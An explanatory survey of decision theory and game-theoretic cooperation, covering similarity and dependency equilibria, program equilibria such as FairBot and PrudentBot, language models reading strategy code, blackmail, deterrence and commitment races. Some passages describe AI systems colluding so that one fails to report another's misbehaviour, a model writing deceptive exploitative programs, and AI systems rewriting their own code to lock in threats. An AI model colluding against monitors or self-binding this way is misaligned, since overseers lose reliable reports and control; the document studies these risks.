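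The similarity value differs from a predictor's accuracy, though the two are easy to confuse. If the other player matches her act with probability R and does the opposite otherwise, cooperating is worth 3R and defecting is worth 5 − 4R. An EDT agent should cooperate only if R is above 5/7, or about 71%. The similarity threshold is lower because a player who doesn't follow the deviation is assumed to carry on as before, not to do the opposite.

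When b is 0, nobody else follows a deviation, and the definition reduces to that of a symmetric Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, everybody follows, so the players must use whichever shared strategy is best for them all. This is Hofstadter's answer. For values close to 1, Kundu and colleagues prove that a player in equilibrium gets at least

best payoff from a shared strategy − (1 − b) × payoff range

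where the payoff range is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. If she got less, she would gain by switching to the best shared strategy, because the other would join her with probability b and she could lose at most the payoff range otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma above, b = 0.9 guarantees her at least 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.5. The bound is cautious, since she actually gets 3.

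Similarity can also rule out bad outcomes that count as dependency equilibria. In the Hi-Lo game, switching from "low" to "high" is worth 2b, so both choosing "low" is no longer stable once b is above 1/2. But some games have no similarity equilibrium for certain values of b. Kundu and colleagues give the example of two sellers who each choose a whole-number price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller receives that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price receives that price plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. When b is 0.45 and both charge 2, a seller will raise her price, because switching to 5 is worth 0.45 × 5 = 2.25. If both charge the same higher price, undercutting by 1 gains her 0.1. Randomising doesn't produce an equilibrium either.

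### The causal objection

A follower of CDT will say that similarity gives her no reason to cooperate, because defecting still dominates and a high b only means that both players will probably defect. Kundu and colleagues accept that a causal decision theorist who regards similarity as mere correlation will defect at every value of b. They offer their concept mainly as a description of how language models respond to information about similarity, and don't claim to settle whether that response is rational.

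Critics accuse players who cooperate for this reason of magical thinking, as though they believed that one choice could change another. Spohn replies on causal grounds that correlated acts can have a common cause. He and his colleagues give the example of two criminals whose long partnership has shaped how both of them think. Each can believe that their choices will match without believing that either choice influences the other.

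Causal theorists answer this by treating a choice as an intervention from outside the causal model, which cuts the act off from its earlier causes, including any common cause. In 2003, Spohn put those causes back into the model, using the reflexive approach with which he later defended one-boxing. He and his colleagues add that the players' beliefs and desires can influence each other before they choose.

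Because the players' choices have a common cause, they can expect their choices to match without believing that one causes the other. But a CDT agent can accept this correlation and still defect, just as she accepts that a lesion causes both smoking and cancer and still smokes. Spohn therefore needs the further claim that a common cause matters when it works through the agent's own decision situation. He says that the players are free to keep their choices linked and cooperate, or to break the link and defect. A causal theorist will ask why a player should keep the link when breaking it alone would earn her 5 instead of 3. If the answer is that she probably can't break it alone, the argument has returned to the dispute between EDT and CDT.

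### More players and unequal positions

Even a player who accepts correlation as a reason will find it weaker in a large group. If each of the n − 1 other players would independently follow her with probability b, they all follow with probability bⁿ⁻¹. At b = 0.9, that is 90% with one other player but only 39% with nine. The guarantee on her payoff also weakens, because 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ replaces 1 − b.

How much this matters depends on whether cooperation needs everyone. In a public goods game, each player can contribute one unit to a pool. The pool is multiplied by m and shared equally among all n players. A contributor gets back m/n from her own unit and m/n from every other unit that her decision brings with it, so contributing is worthwhile when

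(m/n) × (1 + (n − 1)b) ≥ 1

With m = 1.5, this requires b to be at least 1/3 for two players, 1/2 for three and about 0.63 for ten. The threshold never rises above 2/3. If instead every contribution returns half a unit to each player regardless of group size, the threshold falls from 1/2 with three players to 1/10 with eleven. Capraro and Halpern found a similar effect for translucent players, which arises because a larger group contains more people who might notice a defection and respond.

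Price competition is much less forgiving. Capraro and Halpern consider firms that can all charge a high price H and share the sales, but the cheapest firm takes the whole market. A firm that keeps its price high earns something only if every other firm does too. Cooperation can't be rational if β to the power of n − 1 is below L/H, where L is the lowest permitted price. With prices between 2 and 100 and β = 0.8, this rules out cooperation among 19 or more firms, however likely they are to detect a deviation. (Their full condition for cooperation is too lenient, because it overlooks the temptation to charge just below H. With two firms and these prices, that pays unless the chance of detection is at least about one half.)

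Members of a large group are also unlikely to all be equally similar to one another. In the public goods game with three players and m = 1.5, everyone contributing is stable only if each player's similarity values towards the other two add up to at least 1. If two players are exact copies and the third resembles neither, the third will stop contributing. Kundu and colleagues' definition does not settle whether the two copies should keep contributing, since it covers only cases where everyone follows the same strategy.

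Dependency equilibria have no such restriction, but the set of them grows quickly as games get larger. With ten players who each have two acts, a distribution has 1,024 probabilities, and Spohn and his colleagues count only 11 equations that constrain them when every act has a positive probability. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies a way to narrow this set by using a graph to specify which players' choices may depend on each other.

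Neither superrationality nor the similarity equilibrium applies when the players' positions are unequal. If one person proposes how to divide some money and another accepts or refuses, they have no "same strategy" to share. In 2020, Ghislain Fourny suggested an extension of superrationality. It finds the outcome the players would reach if each made her worst case as good as possible, discards every outcome that doesn't improve on it, then repeats the process with those that remain. Only mutual cooperation survives in the prisoner's dilemma, though the method eliminates every outcome in some games.

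Dependency equilibria apply to unequal positions but don't determine who gets what. Spohn and his colleagues consider a proposer who can divide $4 either equally or with $3 for himself. Both divisions are dependency equilibria, the equal one because he may believe that the other person would probably refuse the unequal one. With more ways to divide the money, every division is a dependency equilibrium. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends the concept to players who are unsure of each other's payoffs and also finds many equilibria. Any outcome that makes some players better off than an ordinary equilibrium and none worse off is a dependency equilibrium, so players who all want to cooperate may still have different bargains in mind.

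## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

A player who relies on similarity or on leaked intentions has to estimate how the other player's act varies with her own. Programs can avoid much of this guesswork because one program can read another's code and work out what it will do. In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an act. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs an act, or a lottery over acts, in an ordinary game such as the prisoner's dilemma. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player would gain by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs.

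This is the Nash test applied to programs instead of acts. It allows more outcomes, because when a player changes her program, the other program reads something different and may act differently. The examples below use the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

### Comparing source texts

The simplest cooperating program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984, as did J. V. Howard in 1988, and researchers now call it CliqueBot. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate. A player who submits anything else against CliqueBot gets at most 1, because CliqueBot defects.

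Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, extended this idea to every finite game. His theorem uses each player's threat point, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold her to when she responds as well as she can:

threat point of i = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's acts of i's payoff)

Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs they could get by each following some strategy independently, as long as nobody gets less than her threat point. To support such payoffs, all the players submit the same text, which lists an agreed strategy for each player. If all the texts match, the programs play the agreed strategies. If one player's text differs, the other programs play strategies, also listed in the text, that hold her to her threat point.

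In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat point is 1, so the theorem allows many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Suppose the agreed text has the first player always cooperate and the second cooperate half the time. The first player gets 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, and the second gets 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4. The first would prefer mutual cooperation, but she would get at most 1 by submitting any other program, so this is also an equilibrium.

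Mutual defection is also a program equilibrium. Against a program that always defects, no program can get a payoff above 1, and another program that always defects gets exactly 1. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove more generally that if a set of acts is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, then programs that ignore each other's code and play those acts are a program equilibrium. Players who can read each other's code can therefore cooperate, but may still end up defecting.

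CliqueBot is also fragile. If one programmer adds a comment to the code, or writes the program in Python while the other uses C++, the two programs defect against each other. To cooperate, the players would have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

### Proving that the other program cooperates

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues study one such program, FairBot, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove, in standard arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. If arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

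What two FairBots do is less obvious, since each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. They cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists face this question, and that all of them, himself included, got it wrong at first. The proof that the FairBots cooperate uses Löb's theorem, which says that a theory that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

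1. The first FairBot cooperates if B is provable, and the second cooperates if A is provable. So if B is provable, A is true, and if A is provable, B is true.
2. Suppose that "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable, and so is B.
3. By step 1, both A and B are true.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true. The theory can follow this argument, because it relies only on the two programs' code.
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

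In the five-and-ten problem, the same theorem led a program to take the smaller bill. Its effect depends on which proofs a program acts on. FairBot cooperates if it proves that the other program will cooperate, but it does not act on proofs of defection, so no similar argument leads two FairBots to defect. A program called CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots both defect, because each proves that they both will.

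Two FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers used different programming languages or somewhat different axioms. But FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could have gotten 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that "cooperates" by not making its host sicker, which gives the host no obligation to help the virus in return by infecting her friends.

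PrudentBot, an improvement on FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program defects against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with another PrudentBot, since both pass the two tests.

The second test needs a stronger theory than the first. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but standard arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so proving that even one statement has no proof in arithmetic would also prove that arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. PrudentBot therefore runs its second search in standard arithmetic with an added axiom that standard arithmetic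 is consistent.

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third program. Barasz and colleagues show that a program of this kind can't cooperate with FairBot and also defect against CooperateBot if it considers only how its opponent treats it. Once it can prove that FairBot will cooperate with it, it can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. No program, including PrudentBot, is the best choice against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others.

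As defined so far, FairBot could never run on a computer, because it would have to check infinitely many proofs before defecting. Critch studies a version that checks only proofs of up to k characters, which later authors call DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Löb's theorem doesn't automatically apply to this version, because an argument that combines several short proofs may exceed the limit. Critch proves a bounded version of the theorem and concludes that two such programs cooperate once k is large enough. They can have different code and different limits, provided that each program's limit is higher when its opponent's code is longer. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists how large k must be as an open problem, so nobody yet knows whether a practical program could complete the search.

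### Simulating the other program

A program can avoid proofs by running its opponent's code to see what it does. This works even if the opponent is a large neural network that nobody can prove anything useful about. But if each program begins by running the other, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how its opponent would play against it and copies that move. Oesterheld compares this "ε-grounded FairBot" to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

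Suppose two copies meet. The first stops at once with probability ε. Otherwise it runs the second, which stops with probability ε or runs the first again, and so on. The chain continues beyond n programs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, and its average length is 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the average is 10 programs, and the chain goes beyond 50 about 0.5% of the time. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the earlier ones copy its move, so both players' programs always cooperate.

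A player who submits DefectBot instead gets 5 when the other program cooperates outright and 1 when it copies her. Her expected payoff is

5ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε

This is no more than the 3 she would get by cooperating as long as ε is at most 1/2.

She might do better with a program that defects only some of the time. Suppose it defects with probability δ. The ε-grounded program runs her code with fresh random numbers, so it may see cooperation in the simulation and then meet defection in the game. Compared with always cooperating, her expected payoff changes by

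(3ε − 1)δ − (1 − ε)δ²

With δ = 1 this equals 4ε − 2, which gives the same bound of 1/2. But if δ is small, the first term dominates, and she gains whenever ε is above 1/3. At ε = 1/2, for example, a program that defects half the time earns 3.125. So with these payoffs, two ε-grounded FairBots are an equilibrium only if ε is at most 1/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a payoff of 4 for the lone defector, and its bound is 2/3 for both kinds of deviation.

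The programs treat simple opponents as follows:

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against a rewritten version of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| ε-grounded FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates with probability ε | Cooperates |

Oesterheld also shows that programs based on proof and programs based on simulation can cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded program does too, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. So if there is a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and therefore so does the ε-grounded program. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The ε-grounded program occasionally cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot needs a small change: it must accept a proof that its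 opponent defects against DefectBot with high probability. CliqueBot cooperates with none of these programs. Two programmers who want to cooperate therefore don't need to agree on a method, as long as neither requires the programs' text to be identical.

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* mentions long run times as a drawback of simulation. The method also fails with more than two players. If a program simulates each of two others with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. At ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, so the simulations can multiply without end. A program could simulate just one opponent at random, but if it saw that opponent defect, it couldn't tell whether the opponent had defected first or was punishing the third player.

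Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If there are none, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates every program with numbers removed from the start of the list, so the simulated programs have lower counts and the process must end. The program also learns what everyone did at each earlier stage, as in a repeated game, so it can punish the right player. These programs can support any achievable payoffs that give every player more than her threat point. Cooper and colleagues prove that without a shared list, no simulation-based programs can support the full range of payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem.

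### Proofs that a search will fail

CupodBot appeared in a 2022 paper by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, who did not determine what happens when it meets DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues settled this in November 2026 for a proof system in which swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DupocBot's code into CupodBot's.

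DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that DupocBot defects. Swapping the two programs' names and swapping "cooperate" with "defect" turns each rule into the other, so if both programs have the same search limit, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that CupodBot would cooperate, which is impossible in a system that proves only true statements. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the shared limit is.

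Duclaux and colleagues checked this and their other results in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The formalisation is about 159,000 lines long. They designed its definitions and structure, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code over about two months.

The outcome of some match-ups is still unknown. CupodTrollBot cooperates with every program except CupodBot, which it recognises by searching for a proof that its opponent's code is CupodBot's. Against DupocBot this search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove, within k characters, that CupodTrollBot's search through all proofs of up to k characters fails. Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists, because that depends on an open question about how long a theory's proof that it contains no short contradictions must be.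 DupocBot might therefore defect against CupodTrollBot, even though CupodTrollBot is certain to cooperate with it.

In *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search*, the LessWrong user transhumanist_atom_understander objects to having a program defect when its proof search fails, because the program then needs an arbitrary point at which to give up. The alternative is to search for proofs of "I should cooperate" and "I should defect" at the same time and act on whichever is found first. The difficulty is finding suitable conditions to replace the two "should" statements. In the first attempt, the program cooperated if it found a proof that the other program's cooperation was provable, and defected if it found a proof of its own cooperation. Unless arithmetic is inconsistent, the second condition never applies, and against DefectBot the program ran forever.

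*Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* presented a second version in December 2026. This program defects if it finds a proof of the other program's defection before any proof of its own. It cooperates with itself and with CooperateBot, and it stops and defects against DefectBot. The conditions came from a brute-force search, and the paper gives no rationale for them. Like FairBot, the program fails to exploit CooperateBot, so for now it improves on how FairBot stops but not on how well it plays.

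### Partial knowledge of the other program

A player can often learn something about another program without seeing all of its code, for example by testing it on a few inputs. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a set of probabilities for which program it is facing. They call deviations undetectable if a player can always switch to a program that does what she wants in the actual game but gives the other program the same information. They prove that program equilibria without randomisation then have the same outcomes as the equilibria of the original game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Testing a program can therefore support cooperation only if the program can't distinguish a test from the real game.

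They also simulated populations of eight programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot, in which programs that earned more than average became more common. When the programs could fully identify each other, every population ended up cooperating, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. With less information, each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that it was facing an opponent it would cooperate with. When the required confidence was 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but every population reached full cooperation at 48%.

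The exact figures depend on the choice of programs and on the assumed outcomes of the undecided match-ups. When Duclaux and colleagues reversed their assumption, about 96% of populations still reached full cooperation with full information. They treat this cooperation as a danger because, if one AI system is supposed to report another's misbehaviour, mutual cooperation means that the two collude against the people who rely on the reports.

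### Programs written by language models

Language models can read code without producing proofs about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% of the time when random strings replaced every name in the code. Models of that generation were evidently following the logic of the code. But a program that cooperated based on such readings would lack FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

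Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Before each new match, it could read the code its opponent had used in the last one. When they told it to use deception, it wrote programs that made feints and tried to exploit their opponents more often, but these didn't score much better than them. The players in this experiment met ten times, so they also had the ordinary incentive to cooperate now to get cooperation later.

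In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly rewrite one player's program as the best reply to the other's, using payoffs and software tests as feedback. The method solved several coordination games and a foraging task. Because players in such games gain by working together, these results don't show that the method would find a program like FairBot when defection is tempting.

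### Choosing a program and choosing a policy

A program is a policy whose observations are the other player's code. The other program reads this policy and responds to what it would do, so it acts as a predictor. If a player knows that the other player has submitted FairBot, then under CDT she should submit a program that will cooperate, because the code she submits causes FairBot's response. The same program is the right choice under EDT and FDT. She also doesn't have to suppose anything impossible, because she could submit any of the programs she is comparing.

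In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows how the predictor will respond to each policy. In a program game, the other player also chooses a program, and the best reply to FairBot may be a poor reply to another program. For example, a player who knew she was facing CooperateBot should submit a program that defects. Even a player who chooses between whole policies therefore needs beliefs about what the other player will submit.

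The decision theories disagree when the program is itself the agent. A program that follows CDT each time it runs will defect, because its opponent's act doesn't depend causally on what it outputs now. If the opponent can prove this, it also defects, and each gets a payoff of 1. Critch points out that a program which cooperates benefits because its opponent has read its code, which happens before the program produces its output. He concludes that CDT is inadequate for programs that reason about each other's code.

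A causal theorist can reply, as Schwarz does about binding oneself, that FairBot only carries out a rule someone chose earlier. On this view, the theorems about FairBot help a player choose which program to submit, but they don't show that an agent who is still free to defect should cooperate. Barasz and colleagues see a closer connection between the game and such an agent's choice, since they call the game analogous to Newcomb's problem and drew on alternatives to EDT and CDT in designing their programs. But when they ask whether their results imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, they answer "no, not yet", mainly because real agents can't exchange their code with perfect reliability.

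## Threats, blackmail and races to commit first

FairBot gains from having readable code, but an agent whose choices others can predict may attract people who want to exploit her. A blackmailer has much more reason to threaten her if he expects her to pay than if he expects her to refuse.

### A threat made only to people who will pay

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both him and the agent. He has written a program that, once started, notifies the agent by letter and publishes the information unless she sends him $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and he can't stop the program once it is running. He predicts her responses perfectly and starts the program only if he expects her to pay.

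Once the letter arrives, an EDT or CDT agent pays, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. (In XOR blackmail, CDT recommended refusing because paying couldn't get rid of the termites, but here paying stops the program.) The blackmailer foresees the payment, so he starts the program and she loses $1,000. An FDT agent would refuse. The blackmailer foresees that too, so she never gets a letter and loses nothing. EDT and CDT agents would pay in advance for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

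### When the forecast is wrong or ignored

Refusing is easy against a perfect predictor, because the agent never has to go through with it. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, which is still better than losing $1,000 every time. An FDT agent therefore refuses even with the letter in her hand, and loses a million dollars. If the error rate is above 0.1%, paying is the better policy. (Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent pay at 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110, so they probably meant 0.11%.)

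Some blackmailers may make threats whatever they predict. Let u be the proportion who do, and suppose that the others predict perfectly. An agent who always pays gets a letter from every blackmailer and loses $1,000 each time. An agent who always refuses gets letters only from blackmailers who ignore their forecasts, so her average loss per blackmailer is u × $1,000,000. Refusing is the worse policy when

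u × $1,000,000 > $1,000

that is, when more than one blackmailer in 1,000 ignores the forecast. If the others also make the 0.09% error, about one in 10,000 is enough.

In general, the threshold is the demand divided by the harm. It rises to 10% if the blackmailer demands $100,000. In Schwarz's example, where a payment of $1 prevents ruin, it falls to one in a million if ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Hardly anyone could be confident that so few blackmailers ignore their forecasts, which may partly explain why refusing looks so foolish in his example.

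An agent who could recognise which blackmailers ignore their forecasts would do better to pay those blackmailers and refuse everyone else. But other blackmailers who foresaw this would then have a reason to ignore their forecasts too.

Arbital suggests refusing at random, just often enough to make threats unprofitable. In the mechanical case, the blackmailer gains $1,000 if the agent pays and loses $1,000,000 if she doesn't. If she refuses one time in 1,000, his average gain is $999 − $1,000 = −$1, so he leaves her alone. A blackmailer who threatens her anyway costs her $999 + $1,000 = $1,999 on average, far less than if she always refused. This is better than always paying as long as u is below about 50%. It works only if the blackmailer can foresee how often she refuses and would also suffer from carrying out the threat. Arbital adds that a small expected loss may not deter someone who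 has a chance of finding an easier victim.

### The paradox of deterrence

The mechanical blackmailer makes his threat credible by giving up control of the program. Otherwise, if the agent refused, he would have to publish the information himself, which would cost him $1,000,000 and gain him nothing.

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, considered a similar problem five years before his toxin puzzle. A nation believes that it can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. It can't rely on a bluff, because spies or leaks would probably expose it. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that an attack does 100 units of harm and retaliation adds 50, and that the intention to retaliate reduces the chance of an attack from 50% to 1%. The expected harm is:

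Without the intention: 0.5 × 100 = 50

With the intention: 0.01 × 150 = 1.5

Forming the intention is much the better choice, yet after an attack, acting on it would only raise the harm from 100 to 150.

Kavka presents this as a moral problem. He argues that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on. But a rational and good leader can't form such an intention, because she sees conclusive reasons against the act. She might have to corrupt herself first, for instance through a re-education programme meant to make her vengeful. Kavka concedes that few real situations are like this, since bluffing is usually a promising alternative. In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh (2022) sets out the same problem for a leader who wants only to minimise harm, and asks whether retaliating is rational.

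In 1984 Gauthier held that if it is rational to form an intention, it is rational to act on it, so a leader whose threat fails to deter an attack should retaliate. He withdrew this defence of deterrence in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). Under his later test, carrying out a plan must leave the agent better off than if she had never adopted it, and retaliation does not.

In one of Gauthier's examples, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane. When one proposes to stop contributing, the other threatens to let the lane fall into ruin. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he has no usable lane, which is worse for him than maintaining it alone, as he would have done without the threat. A farmer who promises to return a neighbour's help is in a better position, because he has to keep his promise only after he has received the help, whereas a threat has to be carried out only if it has failed.

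The test also rules out some useful promises. In another of Gauthier's examples, exchanging help with a neighbour is worth 8 to a farmer with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, an average of 6.4. Working alone is worth 5. If he is unlucky, keeping his promise will leave him worse off than if he had never made it, so he should break it. The only promise he can sincerely make is therefore to help if he is lucky. That isn't enough for the neighbour, who expects 8 from such a promise and 9 from working alone.

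Gauthier partly solves this problem by applying the test to general policies. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutters may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. But an agent can't rationally carry out what he calls an "apocalyptic" threat, where carrying it out would harm her more than she could ever gain from the policy. This seems to rule out nuclear retaliation.

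MacIntosh argues that neither of Gauthier's theories makes threats or promises credible. Once an intention has influenced the other side, the agent does best to drop it, and the other side can foresee that she will. MacIntosh thinks she should instead change her preferences so that she wants to carry out the threat.

Updateless choice supports Gauthier's earlier answer without changing what the agent wants. If the numbers are as above and she acts on the policy that was best given her beliefs before the attack, she retaliates. So the reasoning that lets a victim refuse to pay also lets a blackmailer carry out his threat.

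### Chicken between two policy-choosers

If both sides can choose policies, each would like the other to be the one who adapts. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs to the driver who chooses the row are:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Go straight | 1 | −10 |

A driver who foresees that the other will go straight does best to swerve. So if Alice's policy is to go straight whatever she expects Bob to do, and Bob foresees this, he swerves. She gets 1 and he gets −1. Bob could do the same to her. If both adopt this policy, they crash and each gets −10.

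Suppose Alice thinks there is a chance q that Bob has already committed to going straight, and that otherwise he will adapt to her. If she commits, her expected payoff is (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−10) = 1 − 11q. If she waits and adapts, she gets −1 if he has committed and, say, 0 if he hasn't, so her expected payoff is −q. Committing is better if q is below 10%. Her decision about whether to commit therefore has the same payoffs as the original game, with committing in place of going straight.

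### Why thinking longer can hurt

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) calls agents who care only about consequences both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone likely to give in and yield to credible threats themselves. Each therefore wants to commit before learning of the other's commitment. An agent can learn of a commitment by predicting it, so being earlier in clock time is not enough. If Alice works out today that Bob will go straight tomorrow whatever she does, she has already learned of his commitment and will adapt to it.

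Thinking longer can therefore leave Alice worse off. If Bob commits without thinking about her, and she then thinks carefully about him, she discovers that he won't respond to anything she does, so she swerves. She gets less than he does even though she understands the situation better. As Arbital points out, she might even prefer not to know his code. Kokotajlo regards becoming updateless as a way of making many commitments at once, so agents have an incentive to do it early, but the earlier they do it, the less they know about what they are committing to.

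Kokotajlo describes two AI systems that resolve early on to punish bullies but have different ideas of what bullying is. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other objects to any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose the two systems, A and B, are dividing 100 units of a resource, and B can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 66.7 and B 33.3, two-thirds of the maximum for each. If each adopts the standard that favours it, their demands add up to 116.7 units, and each considers the other a bully.

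Kokotajlo isn't certain that this is a serious problem. People seldom make such threats, but he argues that AI systems could bind themselves more easily by altering their own code. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally argued that an agent could resist a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had made its own commitment. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now thinks only that the proposal might prevent a disaster when two commitments overlap slightly. Committing without simulating the rival also doesn't prevent a crash when two drivers both do it.

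### Commitments with conditions

A player can avoid some of these crashes by making her commitment depend on the other player's. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Anthony DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives the example of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma only with someone who has made the same commitment. In Chicken, a driver could commit to tossing a coin to decide who swerves if the other driver has made a matching commitment, and to going straight otherwise. Two such drivers each get 0 on average instead of −10.

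Each driver must be able to check the other's commitment before it is too late to swerve, and both must have chosen the same way to resolve the conflict. The agenda describes a failure in which two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Because neither can verify the other's policy until some time after the other has adopted it, both may commit before either discovers the conflict. A compulsory delay before commitments became binding would give them time to check each other's policies, but each might then wait for the other to back down.

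Arbital proposes a rule for players who disagree about what is fair. One player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who thinks that $5 is fair accepts a lower offer of q dollars with probability

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

The responder accepts $4 about 83% of the time, so a proposer who tries to keep $6 gets slightly less than $5 on average. He therefore gains nothing by making a low offer, provided he can predict how she will respond. If he makes one because he thinks it is fair, they still usually reach a deal. According to Arbital, nobody has derived such a rule from first principles.

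### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach is to make conflict less harmful without deciding who should give way. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how players bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, no matter how they would have bargained without it. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the idea began with unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016.

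Suppose that Alice and Bob each send a program to play Chicken for them. They could proceed as follows:

1. They have the programs choose between two tokens, marked "swerve" and "straight", instead of driving.
2. They instruct the programs to value each pair of tokens exactly as they would value the corresponding acts. Two "straight" tokens therefore count as −10 for each program.
3. They bind themselves to do what the tokens show, except that if both tokens are "straight", they toss a coin to decide who swerves.

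The programs face the same game as before under different names, so they should play it the same way. If they would have crashed, Alice and Bob now get 0 on average instead of −10. Otherwise nothing changes. Alice and Bob don't need to know how the programs play or agree on how they should.

The argument assumes that renaming the acts makes no difference. *Promises Made, Promises Kept (2025)* states this assumption formally for games that have the same structure and no strictly dominated acts (acts that do worse than some alternative whatever the other players do). The assumption seems reasonable, but a program might treat a worthless token less seriously than a real crash.

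Alice and Bob also have to keep to the instructions they agreed on. Suppose Bob's program chooses "straight" 10% of the time. Alice's program scores both tokens at −0.1 because it counts a clash as −10. But a clash is now worth 0 on average to Alice herself, so "straight" is worth 0.9 to her and "swerve" −0.1. She would gain by secretly telling her program always to choose "straight", so Bob needs a way to check its instructions.

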